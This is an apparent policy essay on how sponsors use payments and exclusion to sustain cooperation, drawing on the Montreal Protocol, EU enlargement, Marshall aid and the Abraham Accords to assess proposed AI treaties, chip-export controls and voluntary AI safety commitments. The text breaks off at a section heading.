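The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts substances that damage the ozone layer, used both exclusion and payments. It banned trade in these substances between parties and non-parties. In 1990 its members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the compliance costs of developing countries.

Barrett gives most of the credit to the trade restrictions. They were credible because of *leakage*, the risk that production would move to countries outside the treaty. Leakage would have taken business from the members as well as damaging the ozone layer, so they had their own reasons to cut off trade. When Russia threatened not to comply, the parties hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and this was enough. They also threatened to restrict goods made with the banned substances, but never had to do so.

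The payments persuaded poorer countries to join and, in Barrett's view, made it fair to threaten those that did not. A country with little interest in the ozone layer was not free-riding by staying out, and it would have been harsh to punish it without offering to cover its costs. But the payments also meant that someone had to make sure the rich countries paid.

Trade restrictions on AI might be as credible as those on ozone-depleting chemicals, depending on which states stay out. If strict testing drove developers or customers to a state without such rules, members would have a commercial reason to shut out its products, much as they had in the ozone case. But if that state made the best models or chips, members would hurt themselves by refusing them. A threat against a small state that hosts data centres is therefore more credible than one against the United States.

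Carbon emissions are harder to deal with because almost every product involves some. Barrett thought it practically impossible to calculate the emissions from producing each traded good and tax it accordingly. William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) avoids this calculation by proposing a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, no coalition that cut emissions by much was stable without penalties, but a large one was stable with fairly small tariffs. A higher required carbon price makes the club harder to hold together with tariffs.

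A flat tariff would also suit AI, since customs officers cannot tell how much AI went into a product. However, it could break the world trade rules against discrimination. Barrett thinks even the Montreal restrictions probably did, although no country had complained. A tariff on all goods, imposed because of a state's policy on AI, would be broader and would give more exporters a reason to object.

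### When parties are racing

In the 20-party example, an outsider gains from others' restraint but takes nothing away from them. AI developers may also want to be first, and a cautious developer can lose customers or a military advantage to a careless one.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows progress, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. Otherwise, a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e, which the paper calls *enmity*, measures how much a team minds losing.

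For example, suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses safety s. The other team can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − 0.2, for an expected payoff of about s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore prefers to lose as long as s is no more than 0.2/e. With e = 0.5, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With e = 0.25, that level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

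The paper finds that danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also rises when teams know more about their positions in the race, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to cut corners than one that does not know where it stands. Oversight that made every developer's progress public could therefore make a race more dangerous unless it also limited the risks developers could take.

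The model has no treaties or sponsors, but it suggests that a sponsor could lower e by guaranteeing the losers a share of the winner's gains. This would make the race safer even if nobody signed anything. The model assumes that there is a single race with a single prize, that safety always slows a team down, and that teams cannot make agreements or learn from small accidents.

Han and colleagues study races with *evolutionary game theory*, in which developers tend to copy the most successful strategies. In their models, developers can be safe and slow, or unsafe and fast but at risk of an accident that wipes out their gains. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares fines that slow unsafe developers with rewards that speed up safe ones. In the models, punishment can work, but it can also suppress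 innovation where taking the risk would have been better for society. Rewards avoid this over-regulation and, in several scenarios, lead to development that is both fast and safe.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) adds the option of a pledge. Developers can choose whether to promise to be safe, and only those that break a promise face a sanction, from either the other developers or an institution. This arrangement gave socially beneficial outcomes in every short race the paper examined. The finding depends on the sanction, so it does not apply to pledges that companies can break without consequence, such as the White House commitments of 2023.

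The models also assume that someone can tell whether a developer has kept its promise, which is a strong assumption when much of the relevant work takes place inside the company. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they plan ahead, so a model in which many developers copy one another may describe them poorly. The models also assume that an accident harms the developer that took the risk, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model it harms everyone. If outsiders bear most of the harm, developers have less reason to be careful, and a sponsor must offer a larger incentive than Han and colleagues' results suggest.

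### Treaty designs

Scholefield and colleagues propose a *conditional AI safety treaty* that mainly sets out what members would have to do. Government AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold for audits and test the models themselves. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to enforce a pause. "Conditional" refers to this trigger for a pause. The treaty's listed provisions do not pay anyone to join or exclude anyone for staying out.

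One objection is that the United States and China would both have to take part, and neither has a new reason to do so. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the treaty may need incentives, and consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising. They also expect that governments may act only after seeing actual harm, so they want companies to report incidents. In his work on coalition theory, Barrett notes that two players who meet repeatedly can sustain full cooperation even if they are free to renegotiate, but that this may fail with three or more. An agreement that depends mainly on two governments is in this respect easier to sustain than one among 20. The result assumes that each side can see whether the other is complying, so it depends on inspections that neither government has yet accepted.

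*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) also proposes excluding states that an international organisation has not certified. Certified states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. Scholefield and colleagues explain that Trager and colleagues chose trade partly because an earlier review had found that treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and have some means of enforcement.

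The main objection, a version of Barrett's point about carbon, is that nobody at the border can trace all the AI used in designing a product. A car or a medicine may have depended on AI at many stages. Certifying whole jurisdictions, as the organisation would do, partly answers this because importers would not have to inspect each company or model. But they would still have to know where the AI behind a product came from, which makes these import restrictions harder to enforce than controls on chip exports.

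In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) builds his proposal around that advantage. Under a *Secure Chips Agreement*, participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. The countries withholding chips would mainly be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the critical suppliers are. A state that later complied could buy chips again. The restriction would affect less than 1% of high-end chips.

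The model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and members may export nuclear material to these states only under international safeguards. Belfield argues that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Each nuclear-related good under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced chip depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile. The exporters would therefore keep some leverage after the first delivery, unlike the EU after a candidate has joined.

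Belfield considers three objections. The first is that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips. He replies that existing export controls already do so and that the amount of smuggling seemed small. The second is that China might see the agreement as hostile. He answers that the controls of the time cut China off altogether, while the agreement would at least offer a way back. His answer is weaker on the third objection, that the agreement is unfair, which critics also say of the NPT. A few states would decide who could have a valuable technology, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. An agency that gave buyers a say over the safeguards might reduce that resentment, but Belfield thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is more likely at first.

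The history of the NPT also shows how exporters can weaken their own threat. India never joined, yet in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their restrictions on civilian trade. Other important customers or allies may expect the same treatment. Under Belfield's proposal, chip makers and their governments would be tempted to make similar exceptions, because they lose sales whenever they refuse a buyer. The proposal also assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous numbers of advanced chips. If developers find ways to train them with far fewer, exclusion from the chip market will matter less.

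*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) examines proposals for *benefit sharing*, in which states with advanced AI share resources and technology with states that lack them. The recipients would gain something they could not easily build, which might persuade them to join an agreement. One objection to rewarding states without a frontier developer is that they have little dangerous AI development to restrain, but they could still become what Belfield calls "compute havens", where developers go to escape the rules. Rewarding such a state for adopting the rules early may take fewer resources than excluding it later. A sponsor can limit the risk of spreading dangerous capabilities by sharing money or access to finished services instead of chips or model weights.

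It is harder to tell whether the payers will keep their promise, as it was for the four members in the example. Dennis and colleagues, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest that leading states may share benefits partly to gain more of the world market. If so, paying is in their own interest, which makes the promise easier to believe. But that motive also makes it harder for them to refuse the technology to states that stay out, because those states are customers too.

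## Case and statistical studies of regional cooperation with an outside sponsor

Powerful governments have rewarded other states for cooperating since at least the 1940s, and that record can be used to check the bargaining and coalition models. The best-studied case is EU enlargement, where the reward is membership of the organisation that sets the conditions. In Marshall aid, the Abraham Accords and donor funding in Africa, by contrast, the sponsor rewarded cooperation in a region outside its own.

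### Before and after the offer of membership

In 1993 EU governments agreed on the conditions for joining, known as the Copenhagen criteria. A candidate needs stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. Ten countries joined in 2004, eight of them formerly communist. Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007 and Croatia in 2013.

The case studies behind the external incentives model traced how governments in Central and Eastern Europe adopted EU rules in many policy areas. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's summary of the results, governments adopted few rules, and chose them selectively, before the EU offered membership. After the offer, the EU's conditions became the main reason for adopting rules. Lasting differences between countries cannot explain this change, because the comparison follows the same countries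 over time, but other changes in the region during the 1990s might.

The obstacles to compliance varied with the kind of rule. Where the EU asked for political changes, such as better treatment of minorities, compliance depended on what the government stood to lose. *Costs, Commitments, and Compliance*, which deals with democracy and human rights, finds that even the prospect of membership brought compliance only where complying posed little threat to the government's power. For more technical policy rules, the clarity of the requirement mattered more.

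*European Regional Organizations, Political Conditionality, and Democratic Transformation in Eastern Europe* (2007) finds that the offer of membership made the most difference in unstable democracies, where it strengthened democratic parties and made their reforms harder to undo. The conditions attached to it were largely redundant in the countries that led the way to democracy, and generally ineffective with entrenched authoritarian governments, which gave up the benefits of joining rather than risk losing power.

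Slovakia was one of the unstable democracies. In 1997 the EU left it out of the first group of formerly communist countries to start negotiations, because Vladimír Mečiar's government had acted undemocratically. Mečiar did not change course, but in 1998 a coalition of parties that wanted to join the EU replaced him, and Slovakia caught up in time to join in 2004. Voters also had domestic reasons to want a new government, so the EU's decision may not have determined the result of the election, but it gave the new government a strong reason to reform quickly.

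Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argues that countries that had violated democratic and human-rights norms achieved lasting compliance only if they had the prospect of joining the EU or NATO. Some could still fail to comply even with that prospect.

### A regression on 36 countries

Most of these case studies looked at countries that the EU was willing to admit, and they did not control for economic development. *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz, 2007) addressed both problems with data on 36 post-communist and Mediterranean countries, some of which, such as Egypt and Algeria, had no prospect of membership.

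Schimmelfennig and Scholtz measured democracy with Freedom House's yearly rating of political rights, converted to a scale from 0 (no democracy) to 6 (full democracy). They also classified the best offer the EU was making to each country in each year from 1988 to 2000, by its size and credibility. Because political change often has to wait for an election, they compared each offer with the country's rating four years later. They controlled for income per head, life expectancy, trade with the EU, a land border with the EU, the share of neighbours that were democracies, the calendar year and whether the country belonged to the Islamic Mediterranean. They had 388 observations, each covering one country in one year.

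The table gives the estimated effect of each offer, in points on the democracy scale, compared with no tangible offer at all.

| EU's best offer | Comparing all countries and years | Following each country over time |
|---|---|---|
| Association, low credibility | 1.7 | −0.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Association, high credibility | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Membership, low credibility | 3.1 | 1.1 |
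| Membership, high credibility | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The first column partly reflects long-standing differences between countries, such as those between the Czech Republic and Syria, that have nothing to do with the EU's offers. The second column comes from a *fixed-effects* model, which uses only changes within each country and so removes differences that stayed constant. This reduces the estimated effect of a credible membership offer by about three fifths, to 1.2 points. That is a better estimate of what the offer achieved, and still a large change on a scale of 0 to 6.

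The results for credibility are less clear than the case studies suggest. In the second column, a more credible offer of association is worth almost 1.2 points more than a less credible one, but for membership the difference is only 0.1. One possible reason is that Schimmelfennig and Scholtz rated the offer to the Baltic states, Bulgaria and Romania as having low credibility until 1997, while those governments may have had more faith in it.

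The effect of a credible membership offer remained statistically significant when Schimmelfennig and Scholtz lengthened the delay to five years, measured civil liberties instead of political rights, or left out countries that were already democratic. Smaller offers did less well, and none had a significant positive effect on civil liberties. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz therefore expected the European Neighbourhood Policy, the EU's programme for nearby countries without a prospect of membership, to fail on average at promoting democracy.

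Schönfelder and Wagner (2016), in *Impact of European Integration on Institutional Development*, also found that prospective membership had a positive effect on a different outcome, the World Bank's governance indicators.

### Development or a prior wish to join

Political scientists have long argued that countries become and stay democratic as they grow richer and better educated. If the EU made its best offers to its richest neighbours, development could explain both the offers and the reforms. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz reply mainly that the membership effect remained after they controlled for income and life expectancy. These controls also had strong effects of their own in most versions of the model, so development explains part of the pattern. They add that if EU offers encouraged democracy partly by making countries richer, controlling for income would understate the effect of the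 offers.

A prior wish to join is harder to rule out. Many leaders in the region spoke of a "return to Europe" and might have built democracies whether or not the EU made demands. The fixed-effects model controls for this wish only if its strength stayed constant throughout. The EU also considered democratic progress when deciding what to offer. In 1997, for example, it opted to open negotiations with the most firmly established democracies among the formerly communist candidates. The four-year delay does not fully solve this problem, because a government already reforming may well still be doing so four years later.

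Turkey is better evidence against the critics. It applied to join in 1987 but made its main political reforms only after the EU recognised it as a candidate in 1999. It had therefore wanted to join for more than a decade without making them. But the offer was not the only change. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out that the AKP, which then won power, had its own interest in curbing the old state establishment. For the countries that democratised first, the critics seem largely right, because conditions were mostly redundant there.

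### Weaker results in the Western Balkans and Turkey

The EU has offered the same reward to Turkey and the Western Balkans, but with less success than among the earlier candidates. Across the region, democracy ratings rose until about 2009, then stalled, and fell from 2013. The quality of administration improved more steadily. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier attribute the weaker results mainly to a less credible promise of membership, but also to the greater difficulty of adopting EU rules. Several governments had to deal with the aftermath of war, and some had yet to build a functioning state.

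Between 55% and 59% of EU citizens surveyed from 2005 to 2010 opposed Turkey's membership. Austria and France said they would hold referendums on any accession treaty, and the dispute over Cyprus led the EU to block part of the negotiations. Turkey reformed selectively after 2005 and began reversing its reforms after 2010.

Macedonia passed laws quickly after applying to join the EU in 2004, and the European Commission repeatedly recommended starting negotiations. Greece vetoed them because it objected to the country's name. Reform slowed from 2010, apart from a brief revival in 2012–13 when a settlement seemed possible. These events are unusually good evidence that the credibility of the membership offer matters, because the veto had little to do with whether Macedonia met the membership conditions. In 2019 the country renamed itself North Macedonia to end the dispute. Bulgaria then blocked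 the start of negotiations because of disputes about history and language.

Such vetoes are a recurring problem. Rudneva (2019) describes how Slovenia held up Croatia's accession negotiations because of a border dispute, and how Croatia, once a member, tried to do the same to Serbia because of its treatment of its Croatian minority. Each new member gains a way to press its own claims on the next candidate. Rudneva also criticises the demand that Serbia "normalise" relations with Kosovo, since Serbian leaders fear that this means recognising Kosovo as a state. She still considers the EU committed to enlargement in the region, and cites Croatia's accession as evidence.

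Rewards smaller and quicker than EU membership could still win difficult concessions. Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal in the case of General Ante Gotovina, whom the tribunal later acquitted, when the start of membership negotiations depended on his arrest. Serbia entered a dialogue with Kosovo when refusal would have blocked its path to membership, and the European Commission promptly recommended Serbia for candidate status. Visa-free travel was also an effective reward. On this evidence, a sponsor whose main reward is distant can recover some influence by dividing that reward into stages, provided that it delivers each one.

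Researchers have also questioned the EU's threat to withhold the reward. *Report on EU´s enlargement & neighbourhood policy toolbox* (Schimmelfennig and Kakhishvili 2025) reviews research which finds that the EU let Montenegro and Serbia advance without full compliance. Other studies in the review argue that such progress makes corrupt leaders look respectable at home. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, by contrast, find that the EU has mostly been consistent, because countries with better democracy ratings have advanced further. Both findings can be true if the EU ranks candidates correctly but requires too little of them.

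Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made this problem harder. Four countries became candidates within two years, largely for security reasons. Schimmelfennig and Kakhishvili describe a dilemma for the EU, which can either overlook its conditions to move quickly or insist on them and risk losing the candidates to Russian influence. Russia had already competed successfully with the EU in 2013, when Armenia was about to sign an association agreement with the EU but chose to join the Russian-led Eurasian Union instead.

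*The External Incentives Model Embedded* (2024), which covers Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, finds that higher domestic costs of reform are associated with lower levels of democratic development.

### What happened after countries joined

Once the new eastern members had joined the EU, it could no longer withhold membership to make them comply with its law. *After conditionality* found that during their first four years, virtually all of them still had better compliance records than virtually all the old members.

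*Larger and more law abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier 2017) compares all the EU enlargements since 1973. It counts *reasoned opinions*, the formal warnings that the Commission issues before it takes a government to court, and compares each group of new members with the median old member over about ten years. Only Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s, did worse than the old members. By their sixth year they averaged more than twice as many warnings. The eastern members were also relatively poor and had weak administrations, but unlike the southern ones they had to meet detailed conditions before they joined.

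One objection is that the eastern members copied EU rules into national law and then ignored them. Counts of warnings are difficult to use to check this, because the Commission relies heavily on complaints from citizens and businesses to discover such breaches. Börzel and Sedelmeier cite research on 24 EU laws, which found that the gap between law and practice was no wider in the new members than in the old ones, except in social policy. They accept that some serious problems remain and do not rule the objection out.

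Börzel and Sedelmeier's statistical evidence that earlier conditions caused the good record is fairly weak. The effect was not significant in the first of their three models, but it was significant in one version of the second and both versions of the third. The variable also cannot separate the effect of the conditions from that of anything else that set the eastern enlargement apart. Börzel and Sedelmeier acknowledge this and call the results preliminary.

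*Compliance after conditionality* suggests two ways the conditions could have had a lasting effect. Candidates set up specialised offices to implement EU law, and these could make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the administration. Years of monitoring may also have taught governments to see compliance as part of being a good member. The first explanation fits the model quite well, because a government that has already paid to set up an office needs less reward to keep using it. Some incentives also remained, since the EU's court can fine members that break single-market law.

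Sanctions against democratic backsliding have been much less effective. In Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015, governments concentrated power and weakened checks on it. The EU's treaty allows it to suspend a member's rights, including its vote, but only if every other member agrees that there has been a serious and persistent breach. Hungary and Poland could each block such a finding against the other, so neither had much to fear. The EU had more influence when Hungary broke ordinary EU law, for example by forcing judges to retire early. Hungary changed the rule, but it compensated judges instead of giving them their jobs back.

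Romania's government did back down after breaking the law in an attempt to remove the president. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier explain that it had less to lose, because the president was deeply unpopular and unlikely to win re-election. The Hungarian and Polish governments depended much more on the practices the EU objected to.

The EU has since used a stronger penalty. In December 2022 it suspended about €6.3 billion of funding for Hungary under a rule that does not require unanimity. Hungary passed some judicial reforms the following year, and the Commission released about €10 billion it had been withholding from Hungary under other funds.

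### Marshall aid and European economic cooperation

In June 1947 the US Secretary of State, George Marshall, offered to support Europe's recovery if European governments agreed on a joint programme. Sixteen of them began drawing one up that summer. The Soviet Union refused to take part and pressed Poland and Czechoslovakia, which had shown interest, to stay out. The United States then provided about $13 billion over roughly four years.

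In return, the recipients set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in April 1948. Each signed an agreement with the United States, promising to stabilise its currency and cooperate in lowering trade barriers. Governments that received grants had to set aside an equal amount in their own currency and get American consent before spending most of it. The United States also asked the OEEC's members to recommend how to divide the aid, so they had to examine one another's economic plans.

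OEEC members agreed to free half of their private trade with one another from import quotas by the end of 1949, and later raised the target to 75%. In 1950 they used $350 million of American capital to create the European Payments Union, which made it easier to settle debts between countries. But the United States had wanted closer integration, including a customs union, and did not get it from the OEEC. Britain in particular resisted giving up control. The American threat to withhold aid over this was weak, because the United States could hardly cut off governments it wanted to strengthen against the Soviet Union.

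The United States was more willing to threaten to withhold aid over Indonesia. After Dutch forces attacked the Indonesian Republic in December 1948, it suspended aid to the Dutch East Indies, and American officials later warned that aid to the Netherlands itself was at risk. The Dutch transferred sovereignty a year after the attack, but they also faced a guerrilla war and pressure from the United Nations, so the pressure over aid was only one of several reasons.

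European cooperation continued after the Marshall Plan ended in 1951. Britain and France brought back some quotas during payments crises in 1951 and 1952 but later removed many of them. The Payments Union lasted until 1958, and the OEEC became today's Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 1961. One explanation is that the aid helped governments through the difficult first years, after which trade was worth continuing for its own sake. However, the United States was still giving its allies military aid and protection, so the case does not clearly show what happens when a sponsor stops paying.

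### The Abraham Accords

Under the Abraham Accords, which the first Trump administration brokered, four Arab states agreed to normalize relations with Israel. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed in September 2020, Morocco in December, and Sudan in January 2021. The main requirement was diplomatic recognition, which is easy to verify. The United States offered the signatories very different incentives.

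| Signatory | American offer | What the United States delivered | Relations with Israel at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 50 F-35 fighter aircraft, in an arms package worth about $23 billion | No F-35s; the UAE suspended the talks in December 2021 | Full diplomatic relations; trade agreement in force since 2023 |
| Bahrain | No comparable public offer | A security agreement in 2023, not a published condition of signing | Diplomatic relations, but cooler since the Gaza war |
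| Morocco | Recognition of its claim to Western Sahara | Recognition in December 2020, which the Biden administration kept | Liaison offices, trade and military cooperation |
| Sudan | Removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, and help with debt | Removal in December 2020 and a loan to clear World Bank arrears in 2021 | No bilateral treaty and no embassies |

The UAE also obtained a concession from Israel, which suspended its plan to annex parts of the West Bank. The talks on the F-35s stalled over American restrictions on how the aircraft could be used and concerns about the UAE's Chinese telecoms equipment, but the UAE maintained its relations with Israel and expanded trade. It already had discreet security and business contacts with Israel and shared its concerns about Iran, so it may have been willing to sign without the aircraft. Alternatively, it may have signed because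 of the offer and later found the relationship worth keeping.

Sudan is the clearest case of a reward securing a signature. In August 2020 its prime minister said the transitional government had no mandate to normalise relations with Israel. Within months it agreed to do so, under heavy pressure to get off the US terrorism list, which had cut it off from loans and investment. Removal from the list also required Sudan to pay $335 million to victims of past attacks. The United States delivered most of what it had promised, yet Sudan's relations with Israel developed least. After a coup in October 2021, Washington suspended $700 million in aid, and a civil war began in 2023. The coup and the war, rather than a decision to take the reward and break the agreement, probably explain much of the failure.

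None of the four Arab states in the Abraham Accords had formally withdrawn by the end of 2025, despite the war in Gaza. Kazakhstan announced in November 2025 that it would join, but this required little change because it had had diplomatic relations with Israel since 1992. In December, after Israel recognised Somaliland as a state, Somaliland said it would join too.

Among the states that had not recognised Israel, Saudi Arabia was the one the United States most wanted to do so. In return, Saudi Arabia asked for a defence agreement, help with nuclear energy and a credible path to a Palestinian state. In November 2025 President Trump agreed to sell it F-35s and named it a major non-NATO ally, although it had still not recognised Israel. Trump had other good reasons for closer ties with Saudi Arabia, but the sale left it with less reason to recognise Israel.

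### Donor-funded regional organisations in Africa

African regional organisations rely heavily on outside money. Donors, above all the EU, have long paid for most of the African Union's programmes, while its member states have paid mainly for staff and running costs. In 2016 the members agreed to fund more of the work themselves through a 0.2% levy on certain imports. Several years later, fewer than half were collecting it. As long as donors were likely to pay for the programmes anyway, each member had little reason to introduce the levy.

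The African Union's mission in Somalia, which began in 2007, gives some idea of how states respond when an outside sponsor reduces its payments. The EU paid the soldiers' allowances, and the contributing states sent troops to a dangerous war. In 2016 the EU cut its contribution by 20%. Several governments protested and some threatened to leave, but the main contributors stayed. Kenya and Ethiopia, which border Somalia, had their own reasons to fight there.

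Burundi had no border with Somalia and depended more on the money. The EU had suspended direct aid to Burundi's government over political violence and wanted to pay Burundian soldiers without going through the state. Burundi threatened to withdraw its troops, and in early 2017 the two sides agreed on payment through a commercial bank. The EU's need for the soldiers limited how hard it could press Burundi.

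The Southern African Development Community (SADC) grew out of an organisation that nine states founded in 1980 to reduce their dependence on apartheid South Africa. Foreign donors funded most of its projects, which cost governments little to join, but SADC's court could rule against them. In 2008 it ruled in favour of white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized, and Zimbabwe refused to comply. SADC's leaders suspended the court in 2010 and later adopted plans for a new one that would hear only disputes between states. Donors went on funding SADC, so its members lost little outside support by closing the court to their own citizens.

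The EU also gave SADC's members conflicting incentives. It supported their plans for regional integration, including a customs union by 2010, but negotiated separate trade agreements with different groups of members. A customs union needs a common tariff on goods from outside, which is harder to agree on once members have made different promises to their largest trading partner. SADC missed the deadline. The EU was only partly responsible, because many members already belonged to other trade blocs and some relied on tariffs for revenue.

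### What the two methods can establish

Case studies can establish the order of events and who made the decision. They can show, for example, that Slovakia's policy changed through a change of government. They are less useful for separating several causes that favor the same outcome. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier make this point about Bosnia-Herzegovina and Kosovo, where the reward was distant and uncertain, powerful groups opposed reform and the state was weak. Any one of these might have been enough to prevent progress, so we can learn little from the two failures about which mattered most.

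Researchers also tend to study offers that led to agreements. A sponsor whose private offer is refused may never mention it. A collection of known agreements will then make rewards look more effective than they are.

Regressions can estimate an average effect and separate it from measured factors such as income. But the 388 observations in Schimmelfennig and Scholtz's study are not independent, because they come from only 36 countries and the EU often improved its offer to several at once: to the Central European countries in 1993, to the Baltic states, Bulgaria and Romania in 1997, and to the Western Balkans and Turkey around 1999. If something else encouraged democracy in one of these groups at about the same time, its effect could be wrongly attributed to the offer. The Abraham Accords have far fewer signatories, and each received a different offer, so a regression on them would be meaningless.

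The most convincing evidence comes from rewards that changed for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct, as when Greece blocked Macedonia's progress toward joining NATO and the EU. But the Macedonian government was then tightening its control of the state and might have slowed reform anyway. A researcher would need several such interruptions, in countries with different governments, to be confident that losing the reward slowed reform.

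The estimates from EU enlargement also cannot be applied directly to smaller rewards, because membership brings money, market access and a vote, and is normally permanent. In Schimmelfennig and Scholtz's data, the EU's partnership agreements, which offered modest economic and financial benefits, had no consistent effect on democracy.

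## The documentary record of agreements between AI developers and governments

The United States publicly promised to take Sudan off its terrorism list, so anyone can compare the promise with what Sudan did. Agreements with AI developers are less well documented. The published texts list what the companies will do but rarely what they might get in return. Evidence about offers and threats comes mostly from fact sheets, press reports and the order of events. There is enough of this evidence to reconstruct how three agreements came about: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026.

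### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration proposed the 2023 commitments. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and in March an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the White House invited the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that it left out Meta because it wanted only companies "currently leading in the space". Meta was still among the seven companies that made the commitments in July.

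The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to publish what each model could and could not do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so the agreement required little of a company that was not building one.

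The administration did not publicly offer money, contracts or exemptions. The companies got a White House ceremony and some credit for acting early. The threat of regulation was more visible, because the administration announced in July that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. Its September 2023 fact sheet, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, presented the pledges as steps to take while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action". But nobody suggested that signing would spare a company from regulation. The October order required reports from any developer whose training run passed a compute threshold, whether or not the developer had signed the pledges.

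Under the external incentives model, the prospect of regulation gave a company little reason to sign, because it faced much the same rules whether it signed or refused. It might still have signed in the hope of influencing the order. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues, which suggests they saw the pledge as a stopgap. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate in May to license powerful models, so the threat of regulation was less unwelcome to some companies than to others.

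### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The companies went further than in the 2023 pledges by agreeing to decide for themselves, in advance, what level of severe risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework setting out these thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments contained no penalty for missing that deadline.

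Neither host publicly offered developers anything beyond recognition, and neither had much to threaten them with. The British government had said it would legislate eventually but saw no need to hurry. The EU's member states gave final approval to the AI Act on the day of the announcement, but the Act would bind developers in the European market whatever they signed in Seoul.

Some of the companies had already done most of what the commitments required. Before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic had published a framework with risk thresholds in September 2023 and OpenAI one in December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement. A sponsor would therefore not have needed to offer these three companies much to adopt the commitments. The commitments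 asked more of companies that had no framework, so those companies are the better test of whether the summit changed anything.

### Who wrote the Accord

The idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence came from a conversation that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before the signing, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed concerns over AI regulation (*How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump*, NDTV, 2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the main companies could agree on before they next met Trump. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it.

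*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) compares this account with one Politico published later the same day. Politico's five sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, and two of them added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. All the sources were anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, so the account is not certain. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, a syndicated report, instead gives Trump the leading part, describing him as having brokered the agreement.

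If Zuckerberg did draft the text, the Accord does not fit the external incentives model, in which the sponsor sets the conditions. A company that helps to write the conditions can make them easier for itself to adopt. The Accord may also have been partly a favour from the companies to the president. AI had become a volatile issue in the elections of 3 November, five weeks after the signing, and NDTV reports that Trump had rejected calls for more regulation. A signed promise from the industry gave him an answer to critics who wanted new laws.

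Washington had already made a less public arrangement with developers that summer. In June, Trump had ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing frontier models, and on 4 August the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to the framework but the administration did not plan to publish it. Her sources said that developers could volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government review before release, during which access would be limited even for the company's own staff. A coalition of groups asked the administration to release the document so that Congress could use it in drafting legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

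The framework shows that leading developers were willing to cooperate with the government before anyone had thought of the Accord. It might also have rewarded them, since some customers could prefer a model that the government had reviewed. No published account connects the framework to the decision to sign in September.

### What the signatories agreed to do

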